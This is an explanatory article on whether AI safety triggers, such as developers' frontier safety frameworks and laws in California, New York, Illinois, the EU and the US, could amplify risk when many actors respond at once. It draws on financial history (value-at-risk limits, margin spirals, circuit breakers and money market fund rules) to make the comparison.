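# Can AI safety thresholds amplify risk by making many actors respond at once?

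## What are AI safety triggers, and who responds to them?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before release. Many have also published promises about what they will do if a test finds one, such as tightening security or holding the model back. A rule like this, which ties a set response to a set signal, is a safety trigger. Safety triggers are appealing because people agree on the response in advance, when they aren't under pressure from a launch date or a rival product. Governments have since begun to base laws on the companies' promises.

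Finance has used triggers for far longer than AI has. Rules that protected individual firms have at times made many firms sell, withdraw or stop lending together, which worsened the danger each was guarding against. Nobody has shown that an AI trigger has caused a system-wide crisis. But companies and governments keep adding AI triggers, many of them similar, so it matters what the triggers require and who has to respond.

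### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has four parts: a signal that somebody measures or observes, a threshold at which the signal requires a response, the response itself, and a responder who has to carry it out.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, contains a fairly typical example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of such policies. The signal is evidence from OpenAI's tests of how much a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. The threshold, which OpenAI labels High, is meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. The responder is OpenAI, and the response is to put safeguards in place that sufficiently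 reduce the risk before it releases the model.

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Leverage is the size of a firm's assets relative to its capital, so a bank with $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital has leverage of 12.5. Suppose a regulator requires capital of at least 8% of assets, a simplified version of real bank rules. The signal is the ratio of capital to assets, the threshold is 8%, the responder is the bank, and the response is to raise new capital or shrink. If the bank loses $2 million on bad loans, it has $6 million of capital against $98 million of assets, or about 6.1%. Unless it finds new investors, it must shed about $23 million of loans to get back to 8%, more than ten times what it lost.

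Two other terms recur in the financial history. Margin is the money or assets a trader must post to cover possible losses on a position. A fire sale occurs when many holders are forced to sell assets at once, at falling prices.

Economists call a rule procyclical when the response it requires strengthens the trend that triggered it. A capital rule can be procyclical because it can lead banks to stop lending in a downturn, which can make the downturn worse. OpenAI's rule has no obvious feedback loop of this kind, because adding safeguards to one model does not by itself make the next one more dangerous. It is harder to tell whether a loop could arise indirectly, for instance through competitors or customers.

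### Developers

Developers set most of the triggers that depend on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that names its thresholds and what it will do at each. Anthropic introduced the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

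The typical framework has two steps, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer first assesses whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released without delay if the safeguards are ready. The developer is expected to pause only if the safeguards fall short.

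Commitments to pause are also less common than commitments to safeguards. METR found that all twelve frameworks include measures against misuse of released models. Eleven include measures to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

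### Cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which developers train and run models, and some also sell access to other companies' models. Their triggers are mostly contractual. Terms of service typically let a provider suspend a customer's access if it suspects the customer of breaking its usage rules or endangering the security of the service. These triggers depend on the customer's conduct rather than on what a model can do.

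The AI laws described below place duties on developers, not on the companies that rent computers to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are developers that also run large cloud businesses, and each has its own frontier safety framework.

### Governments

Most of the new laws determine which developers they cover by the amount of computing used to train a model. What a covered developer must then do depends largely on the model's capabilities, and legislators have mostly let developers set those capability thresholds themselves.

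The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in effect turns a voluntary trigger into a binding one, at whatever level the company chose. Its strictest duties apply to a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Breaking that framework violates the Act, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

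California's SB 53 came first and uses the same approach. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed amendments that brought the RAISE Act into line with SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely match New York's, but Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws also contain an incident rule, which requires developers to report serious safety failures within a set time.

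The EU's AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce the risks. According to the Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, which explains how to meet these duties. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so a developer that complies always has another threshold ahead of it.

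The Commission can also respond by demanding access to a model, requiring safeguards, fining a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or requesting that it withdraw a model from the market. It treats technical talks with companies as its first tool, so it would normally hold talks before requesting a withdrawal. A separate amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delays the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while negotiations continued, found that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

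The US federal government has chosen to set a capability threshold itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not give the government power to require a licence.

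OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). By mid-October, the administration had still not released the text (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). People briefed on it said that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Developers who were not at the meeting may therefore not know where the threshold lies.

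The dates for Illinois below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Trigger | Responder | Signal and threshold | Response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Developers | Test results against the developer's own capability thresholds | Stronger security and safeguards; in some, a halt | Twelve published by December 2025, on METR's count |
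| Cloud terms of service | Cloud providers | Suspected breach of usage or security rules | Suspension of the customer | In force through contracts |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers; European Commission | 10²⁵ operations for coverage; capability tiers under the Code | Notify, assess and reduce risks; the Commission can fine or restrict | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
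| California SB 53 | Large developers | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue for coverage; own capability thresholds | Publish and follow a framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | As in California | As in California | Amended version takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Signed July 2026; disclosure duties from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
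| US pre-release framework | Developers that take part; federal agencies | Hacking ability on a classified benchmark | Early government access, up to 30 days | Agreed August 2026; voluntary |

### How alike are the frameworks?

The frameworks cover much the same dangers. METR compared the contents of twelve frameworks without grading them. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover offensive hacking, with Cohere's also listing malware. Only six name the automation of AI research, in which models speed up the development of their successors, and only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, include the manipulation of people. The Frontier Model Forum's narrower survey of its six members found that all of them covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

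The thresholds for biological weapons are also worded similarly. Anthropic's refers to significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's refers to meaningful help for a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a science education, and G42's refers to someone with only introductory biology. Anthropic and OpenAI also set a higher threshold, which Anthropic defines as helping state weapons programmes and OpenAI defines partly as helping experts develop new threats.

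Two companies with similar wording could still reach different verdicts on the same model because they use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before counting the effect of safeguards. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon ask what a model adds to the tools already available, so a new model has to do more to cross their thresholds as those tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up although no single model crosses a threshold. Some frameworks also contain a competitor-adjustment clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

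Developers also use different kinds of thresholds and different numbers of risk levels. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. Microsoft assigns a capability one of four risk levels, while Amazon describes a single critical threshold in each area. These differences make it less likely that every developer would cross a threshold on the same day.

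It is less certain what developers would do after crossing a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, since those older industries had decades to develop their practices. The grades also involve judgement, and they measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does.

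The companies' wording affects whether they would respond together more than their scores do. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Most also avoided committing to large steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders will find it hard to predict what a company would do. This vagueness makes it less likely that all developers would halt together, but also that any one of them would halt when it should.

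These comparisons describe documents from 2025, and companies revise them often. The documents are probably becoming more similar. New York and Illinois both require large developers to explain how they build industry-consensus practices into their frameworks, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard". The federal government also tests models from several of the same companies. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

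Suppose researchers find a better way to draw out a model's hacking ability, and several developers learn in the same week that their models are over the threshold. Each developer wrote its rule with its own model in mind. What happens when they all respond to the same finding at once?

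## How can a rule that protects each firm endanger them all?

A rule can endanger the firms that follow it if each firm's response changes the signal that the others respond to. In a financial market, that signal is often a price or a measure of how much prices are moving. When a bank sells assets because markets look risky, it pushes prices down, which makes markets look riskier to every other bank with the same rule.

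Economists call the danger that builds up this way endogenous risk. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, define it as the risk that the financial system adds to the risk that was already there. It starts with bad news from outside the system, such as a government default. Prices fall, so banks lose money and their measured risk rises. Their risk limits then require them to sell assets. The selling lowers prices again, which causes more losses and raises measured risk further, so the banks have to sell more even without further news.

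Danielsson and colleagues compare this to London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that became known for wobbling. When a gust of wind makes the bridge sway, each pedestrian sensibly shifts stance to keep their balance. If enough of them shift in the same direction at once, they push the bridge further, and it keeps swaying after the wind has dropped.

Much bank regulation rested on the idea that if every bank is safe, the banking system is safe too. This is a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. Whitehead points out in *Destructive Coordination* that financial regulation encourages firms to behave alike, while the basic tools for managing financial risk assume that they act independently.

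### Value-at-risk

The risk limit in most of these arguments is based on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 1% level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one day in a hundred.

VaR depends heavily on volatility, the standard deviation of price changes. If price changes follow a bell curve, losses of more than two standard deviations occur about 2% of the time. A simple VaR estimate is therefore twice the volatility multiplied by the value of the assets.

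Banks adopted VaR quickly. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) reports that the share of banks and securities firms disclosing VaR figures in an international sample rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001. From January 1998, international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed for trading.

A VaR limit allows a bank to hold more assets when markets are calm. Suppose a bank's equity (its capital) must be at least 2 × volatility × assets. At a volatility of 5%, the bank's assets can be at most 10 times its equity. At 4% the maximum rises to 12.5 times, and at 6% it falls to 8.3 times. Banks that follow this rule can all grow during a quiet period, and they all have to shrink when volatility returns.

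### An example with ten banks

Suppose ten identical banks each have assets of 100 and equity of 10. At a volatility of 5%, the rule above requires each bank to have equity of exactly 10, so every bank is already at its limit.

Bad news then lowers prices by 2%. Each bank's assets are now worth 98, and because its debts haven't changed, its equity falls to 8. Measured volatility rises to 6%, so equity of 8 supports assets of only 66.7 (8 divided by 0.12). Each bank must sell assets worth 31.3. At the old volatility it would have had to sell 18, so the rise in measured volatility accounts for the other 13.3.

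If only one bank is in this position, and the market is large enough to absorb its sales at the current price, the rule works as its designers intended. The bank ends up a third smaller, still has equity of 8, and can stop selling because it meets the rule again.

Now suppose all ten banks sell, and every 100 of assets sold lowers the price by 1%. Together they sell 313, so the price falls by 3.1%. Each bank loses a further 2.1 on the assets it kept, which leaves its equity too small for those assets too.

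| Round | Each bank's assets | Equity | Most the rule allows | Each bank sells | Price then falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 8.0 | 66.7 | 31.3 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 64.6 | 5.9 | 49.3 | 15.3 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 48.5 | 5.2 | 43.0 | 5.5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 42.7 | 4.9 | 41.0 | 1.7 | 0.2% |

Each round of sales is smaller than the last, and each bank ends with assets of about 40 and equity of about 4.8. The price has fallen by 7.3% in total, including 2 percentage points from the original news. Each bank has lost 5.2, of which 3.2 came from the banks' own selling. All ten now comply with the rule, but each has less than half the equity it started with.

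The example assumes that banks sell immediately, cannot raise new capital, and get the price from the start of each round. It also assumes that price falls are permanent and that nobody steps in to buy when assets become cheap. These simplifications mostly make the outcome look worse than it would be. Holding volatility at 6% makes it look better, because falling prices would normally raise measured volatility. If it rose to 7% after the first round, each bank would have to sell 22 in the second round instead of 15.

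### Volatility as a fixed point

The rise in volatility from 5% to 6% in the example is an assumption, but Danielsson and colleagues built a model in which volatility results partly from the banks' own trading.

The banks in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care about average profit and don't mind uncertainty. Any caution they show must come from their VaR limit, which caps VaR at their capital. They trade with value investors, who buy more as the price falls and whose demand also shifts at random. These random shifts create fundamental volatility, the volatility that would exist without the banks.

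How much the banks hold depends on how volatile they expect prices to be, but their trading also affects how volatile prices are. Suppose they all expect volatility of 20%, and their trading on that basis produces 25%. They were wrong, so they will change their expectation, and their trading will change with it. The model settles at the level of volatility that the banks' trading produces when they expect exactly that level. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. In this model it has an exact solution:

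volatility = fundamental volatility × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w)

Here w is the size of the value investors relative to the banks' capital, so it rises as the banks lose money. Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function. When the banks have plenty of capital, w is small and volatility is below its fundamental level, because the banks can absorb shocks by buying when others sell. As their capital shrinks, volatility rises above the fundamental level. If they lose all their capital, they stop trading and volatility returns to the fundamental level.

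The climb happens because poorly capitalised banks have to sell when the price falls, whereas buyers normally want more of something when it gets cheaper. The fall forces them to sell by reducing their capital and tightening their limit. In one simulation, Danielsson and colleagues ran the same sequence of shocks with and without these banks. Prices rose further and then crashed harder when the banks were included.

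The model also implies that unrelated assets will start to fall together in a crisis, because the same banks are selling all of them. It suggests that a calm market is a poor guide to risk, since the banks' own buying may partly explain the calm.

It is less clear how much of a real crisis this mechanism explains. In *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, Mizrach (2013) asks whether the change in volatility is large enough to explain the events of 2007 to 2009. The VaR limit doesn't seem to have constrained Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in 2008, until the bank began selling assets in the summer of 2007. Mizrach thinks a fuller theory would also need to include exposures hidden off balance sheets, complex assets, crowded trades and the sudden loss of short-term funding.

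### Margin spirals

Lenders' rules can create the same kind of loop without any regulator. A trader who buys a security with borrowed money must put up part of the price as margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* models lenders who use VaR to set the margin high enough that a fall in price would exceed it only about 1% of the time.

Two spirals can follow. In a loss spiral, falling prices cause losses on what traders own, so they sell, and prices fall further. In a margin spiral, large price moves lead lenders to demand more margin, so a trader's capital supports a smaller position even if the trader hasn't lost anything. Each spiral worsens the other, so together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

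Brunnermeier and Pedersen give a numerical example. A security's price was 130, and its true value has since fallen to 120. Customers want to sell 30 units, and the traders who might buy them have capital of 900. The lenders see only prices, and they set a margin on each unit of roughly 2.33 × (10 + 0.3 × the size of the latest price move). A larger fall in price therefore raises the margin and reduces the number of units the traders can afford. At a price of 120, the margin is about 30, so they can afford about 30 units. At 105, the margin is about 41, so they can afford only 22.

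This market can settle at a price of either 120 or about 94. If the traders lose 150 on other business, they can afford only about 25 units at 120, fewer than customers want to sell. The market can then no longer settle at 120, so even a small loss can make the price fall suddenly to a much lower level.

The outcome is different if lenders know why the price has fallen. Suppose the price is 105 and a lender knows that the true value is still 120 and that the price will soon recover. The expected recovery protects the lender against loss, so the lender needs a margin of only about 15, and the traders could afford almost 60 units. The same VaR formula now helps to stabilise the market. However, Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that margins tend to rise in real liquidity crises, and that lenders mostly set them from past price moves.

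### Which assumptions carry the result?

Changing one assumption at a time in the ten-bank example shows how much depends on each.

| Version of the example | Assets at which each bank that follows the rule ends |
|---|---|
| All ten banks follow the rule | About 40 |
| Five banks follow the rule; the others keep what they have | About 56 |
| One bank follows the rule | About 65 |
| All ten follow it, and the price falls 1% for every 50 sold | About 11 |
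| All ten follow it, but each starts with equity of 14 | 98 (no sales) |

The effect of a rule depends heavily on how many banks follow it. Persaud's *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, an essay that won a finance prize in 2000, describes this as a paradox. If one or two banks use a VaR limit and the rest don't, the limit protects those banks and gives the system a little support. If every bank uses one, and the banks follow each other into and out of markets, the limit adds to the risk of a system-wide crisis. The effect also depends on how much capital the banks start with. Those well above the minimum, as in the last row of the table, can take the loss and the higher volatility reading without selling anything.

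The banks must also receive the same signal at about the same time, which usually means they hold similar assets. Otherwise, some would buy what others were selling, with little effect on prices. Persaud gives three reasons why banks end up with similar holdings: copying others is a way to use their information, pay often depends on performance relative to rivals, and a banker who is wrong alone is more likely to lose their job than one who is wrong along with others.

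Persaud imagines a group of banks that all own Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news about the technology shares pushes the most exposed banks over their limits, and they sell both. Prices in both markets fall and become more volatile, which pushes less exposed banks over their limits. The Korean property market has a crisis although nothing has happened in Korea. Persaud offers some evidence for this. Currency crises in the 1990s spread more between countries that shared investors than between countries that traded with each other.

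Other evidence suggests that banks' positions were less alike than this argument requires. Jorion cites a study of six American banks whose daily trading revenues had an average correlation of only 0.17 between January 1998 and March 2000, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. The average roughly doubled over five-day periods. Another study found that changes in the futures positions of similar institutions had average correlations close to zero. These averages come mostly from ordinary days, so they can't rule out that banks sell together in a crisis, but they are evidence against the idea that banks with VaR limits generally trade as a herd.

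Jorion also describes features of the capital rule that would slow the loop. The rule usually relied on a bank's average VaR over 60 business days, so a few turbulent days changed the requirement only gradually. For large American banks, capital for trading risk was about 2% of the total requirement, and banks held more capital than required. Banks' internal trading limits can react much faster than the rule, so they seem the more likely cause of sudden selling.

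The size of the price impact matters even more than the number of banks. When the price impact doubles, each bank ends with assets of 11 instead of 40. Without any price impact, all ten banks would stop selling after the first round, no matter how similar their rules and holdings were.

Price impact depends in turn on who is available to buy. In the example, the price falls because the buyers of the 313 that the banks sell in the first round want a discount. If a large investor with no VaR limit were willing to buy everything at the existing price, there would be no second round. *Liquidity Black Holes*, a working paper on capital flows to developing countries, argues that a market needs participants who behave differently from one another, and that the spread of similar risk systems has made them more alike. Persaud suggests that hedge funds, whose freedom from regulation worries many people,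 may have made markets safer by buying when banks had to sell.

### The case for the rule

VaR limits can also prevent crises. Daníelsson and Zigrand (2007), in *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk*, model an economy in which the danger is a shortage of cash. Investors who are more willing to take risks borrow heavily to buy large stakes in firms. Each is too small to affect the whole economy, so each ignores the danger its borrowing creates for others. If the firms suddenly need more cash than their indebted owners can provide, production collapses everywhere, because the firms depend on each other's output.

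A VaR limit prevents regulated investors from building up such large stakes. Some of the assets they give up go to investors whom the rule doesn't cover. The limit does more than move the danger to those investors, because it also lowers prices, which leaves buyers with more cash. Daníelsson and Zigrand prove that, if all investors start with the same mix of assets, tightening the limit reduces the chance of a collapse.

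The limit has drawbacks in normal times. It moves risk to people who are less willing to bear it and will accept it only at a discount. Prices become more volatile, a sale of a given size moves them further, and unrelated assets begin to move together.

If almost every investor is subject to the limit, the market can also fail to clear, meaning that no price exists at which buyers will take everything on sale. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the limit still restricts how much risk each investor can hold. Daníelsson and Zigrand find that a market-clearing price always exists as long as some investors are exempt. Choosing whom to exempt is awkward, because investors who are happy to take risks are useful buyers in a crisis, but their borrowing also causes the danger, and the rule works less well if it leaves them out.

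Danielsson co-wrote both this paper and the later one on endogenous risk, and their results are compatible. In both models, VaR limits make prices more volatile when banks are under strain. The earlier model also includes a disaster that the limits make less likely. If that disaster would be bad enough, the best policy is a moderately strict limit, which adds some volatility but lowers the chance of collapse.

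*Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) examines when a VaR-style rule is the best choice. Its model has one bank, which adjusts its borrowing to a target, and one fund, which buys an asset when its price is below its true value. The paper compares rules by the average size of large losses to the whole financial system, holding average borrowing fixed. Requiring the bank to cut its borrowing when volatility rises works best if the bank is small, borrows little and faces large outside shocks. If the bank is large or borrows heavily, its own trading causes more of the volatility, and a nearly constant limit on leverage works better.

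Aymanns and colleagues found that relaxing the limit as volatility rises can also make the market unstable if the rule goes too far. The risk to the system fell sharply when the bank moved towards its target more slowly.

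## What happened when financial safety rules fired together?

It is hard to tell how much harm a safety rule did in a real crisis, because the bad news that triggered it also did harm. If prices fall by 10% after risk limits force banks to sell, some of that fall would have happened without the limits. To separate the two effects, researchers have to find something that was affected by the same bad news but not subject to the rule.

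On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 20%. Many funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell as prices fell. Economists still disagree about how much this selling added to the crash.

Researchers have better data on five later episodes.

### Bank lending in Germany after 2008

In 2007, German banks began to use a new method of calculating how much capital they needed, under the international Basel II rules. Each bank used its own model to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and it needed more capital for riskier borrowers. When the estimates rose, the bank had to find more capital or lend less. Every increase in estimated risk raised the requirement a little, so no single threshold triggered this response.

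Banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, and loans that had not yet moved kept a fixed capital charge. In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and lending to German firms became riskier. Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2013), in *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, recognised this as a natural experiment. The same shock had hit two groups of loans within the same bank, one whose charges rose with risk and one whose charges stayed the same.

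The published version, *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2016), reports that capital charges on the risk-based loans rose by 0.5 percentage points. Banks cut those loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed charges, so each extra euro of required capital went with a loss of about four to eight euros of lending.

Behn and colleagues found an even stronger effect on firms' total borrowing, which suggests that firms didn't make up the difference by borrowing from other banks.

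This design deals well with the most obvious alternative explanation, that banks lent less because they had lost money, since a bank's losses would have affected both groups of loans. The comparison assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, and it covers only half of a procyclical loop. Higher measured risk led banks to lend less, but it is unclear whether the shortage of credit then made more firms fail and raised measured risk again.

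*The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Repullo and Suarez, 2012) models banks that can't always raise new capital when they need it, so they hold some extra in advance. In this model, Basel II is significantly more procyclical than the rules it replaced, but it also makes banks safer, which is a benefit to weigh against the lost lending.

### Circuit breakers in China and the United States

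A circuit breaker stops trading across a whole stock market when an index falls by a set percentage. It is a cliff trigger, which requires no response until the signal reaches a threshold and then requires the full response at once. American regulators introduced one in 1988 in response to the 1987 crash. They hoped a pause would give investors time to calm down and gather information.

China introduced its own stock market circuit breakers in January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5% and trading stopped. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the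 index reached both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted only 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

Market participants have long suspected that circuit breakers have a magnet effect, in which people rush to sell before a halt and so push the price towards the threshold. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* that the prospect of a halt can lead traders to act earlier, which can make prices more volatile.

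Chen and colleagues built a model that explains why sensible people would do this. It has two groups of investors who disagree about how much a stock will pay, and it assumes no panic or inside information. The optimists borrow money to buy more of the stock. They can manage the debt while they can sell at any time, but once the market closes they are stuck with their shares, however bad the news. Any who still owed money could be ruined, so they sell shares to pay off their loans before the close. The pessimists will buy those shares only at a price they consider fair, so the price at the halt depends entirely on their opinion, even if they own a small fraction of the market's wealth.

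Because the optimists know this, they start to sell while the price is still some way above the line, and their selling makes the price more likely to reach it. The effect is stronger early in the day, when a closure would last longer. In the model, very large daily price swings become rarer, as a regulator would want, but moderately large ones become more common.

The model also implies that regulators will probably set a threshold too close if they base it on how often the market fell that far in the past. The past data come from a market in which nobody was trying to sell before a halt.

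The Chinese episode fits this account but can't confirm it. Trading was halted on only two days, and the market was already falling, so prices might have dropped by 7% anyway. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, examined volatility and traders' behaviour on those two days and judged the circuit breakers unfavourably. But evidence on the magnet effect is scarce in general, as Wong, Kong and Li note in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, and circuit breakers are rarely triggered.

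American data cover a longer period. For the published 2024 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades between 2013 and 2020 in futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to Vereckey's summary, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as the index approached the threshold, prices became more volatile at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely, and trading increased, all of which matches the model. But a market close to the threshold has already fallen sharply that day, and investors would probably be nervous even without a circuit breaker.

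In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, falls in the S&P 500 triggered the US market-wide circuit breaker four times in ten days. Each time, a 7% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, but the index never fell far enough to trigger the second halt, at 13%. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

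Exchanges operate circuit breakers, so the WFE has an interest in the answer. But its study looks directly at what traders did before real halts, and the result is some evidence against the magnet theory. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Both sides therefore think trading was fairly orderly, but they disagree about whether the halts helped.

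The spacing of the thresholds may help explain why the Chinese market fell straight to its second threshold and the American market didn't. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, in a normally more volatile market, while the first two American thresholds are six points apart.

Something similar to China's experience happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when the US thresholds for halting trading were closer together than they are now. A 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the restart, the fall reached the second threshold of 550 points, and the market closed early.

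Circuit breakers may still do more good than harm. A halt can interrupt a run, in which people sell mainly because they expect others to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes halts as the standard tool for this purpose. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers could raise or lower investors' overall welfare.

### Money market funds and the 30% line

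Companies and other large investors keep spare cash in money market funds, which lend it for short periods and let investors withdraw it on demand. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies. These loans are usually safe but hard to sell quickly, so prime funds are vulnerable to runs.

After a run in 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, gave prime funds a new defence that took effect in October 2016. If a fund's weekly liquid assets, those that turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets, the fund could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals, or both.

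The SEC intended the funds to respond to this signal, but investors had a reason to respond first. Each withdrawal uses up liquid assets and brings the fund closer to the threshold for everyone who stays. An investor who expects others to leave should try to leave before them. Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, warned of this in 2014, when the commission approved the rule by three votes to two.

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30% of the funds' assets. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared how quickly money left funds at different distances from the threshold for weekly liquid assets. Before the crisis, a fund's level of weekly liquid assets made no difference to outflows. During the crisis, a fund whose level was 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard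 deviation) lost an extra 0.9% of its assets each day, about a third of the average daily outflow. This relationship was about a third stronger for funds with levels below 40% than for those above 50%.

Investors might have withdrawn because a fund with few liquid assets is weaker, rather than because of the rule. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at daily liquid assets, which turn into cash overnight. Funds also published this figure, but no fee or suspension depended on it. Investors who feared that a fund would run out of cash should have cared about it at least as much as the figure the rule used, yet it had no detectable effect on withdrawals.

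In 2020, a fund with weekly liquid assets ten percentage points lower lost an extra 1.4% a day to withdrawals. In the 2008 run, before the rule existed, the equivalent figure was about 0.2%, and withdrawals did not speed up as funds' weekly liquid assets approached 30%.

Cause and effect could also have run the other way, since withdrawals reduce liquid assets. Li and colleagues addressed this by using loans that were already due for repayment during the crisis. These repayments raised a fund's liquid assets regardless of what its investors did, and the effect of liquid assets on withdrawals remained.

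Together these checks are good evidence that the rule made investors leave some funds faster, but they show less about the size of the whole run. Institutional prime funds also lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks in 2008, when there was no such rule, although that run had a different cause, a fund's losses on Lehman's debt. Many investors would probably have left in 2020 under any rule, but Li and colleagues do not estimate how many.

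Only one fund fell below the 30% line during the crisis, and it neither charged a fee nor suspended withdrawals. Any harm the rule did came from investors expecting fees or suspensions that never happened. The rule also made it harder for funds to use their reserves. They held liquid assets to pay investors who wanted to leave, but paying out those assets brought them closer to 30% and could frighten the remaining investors.

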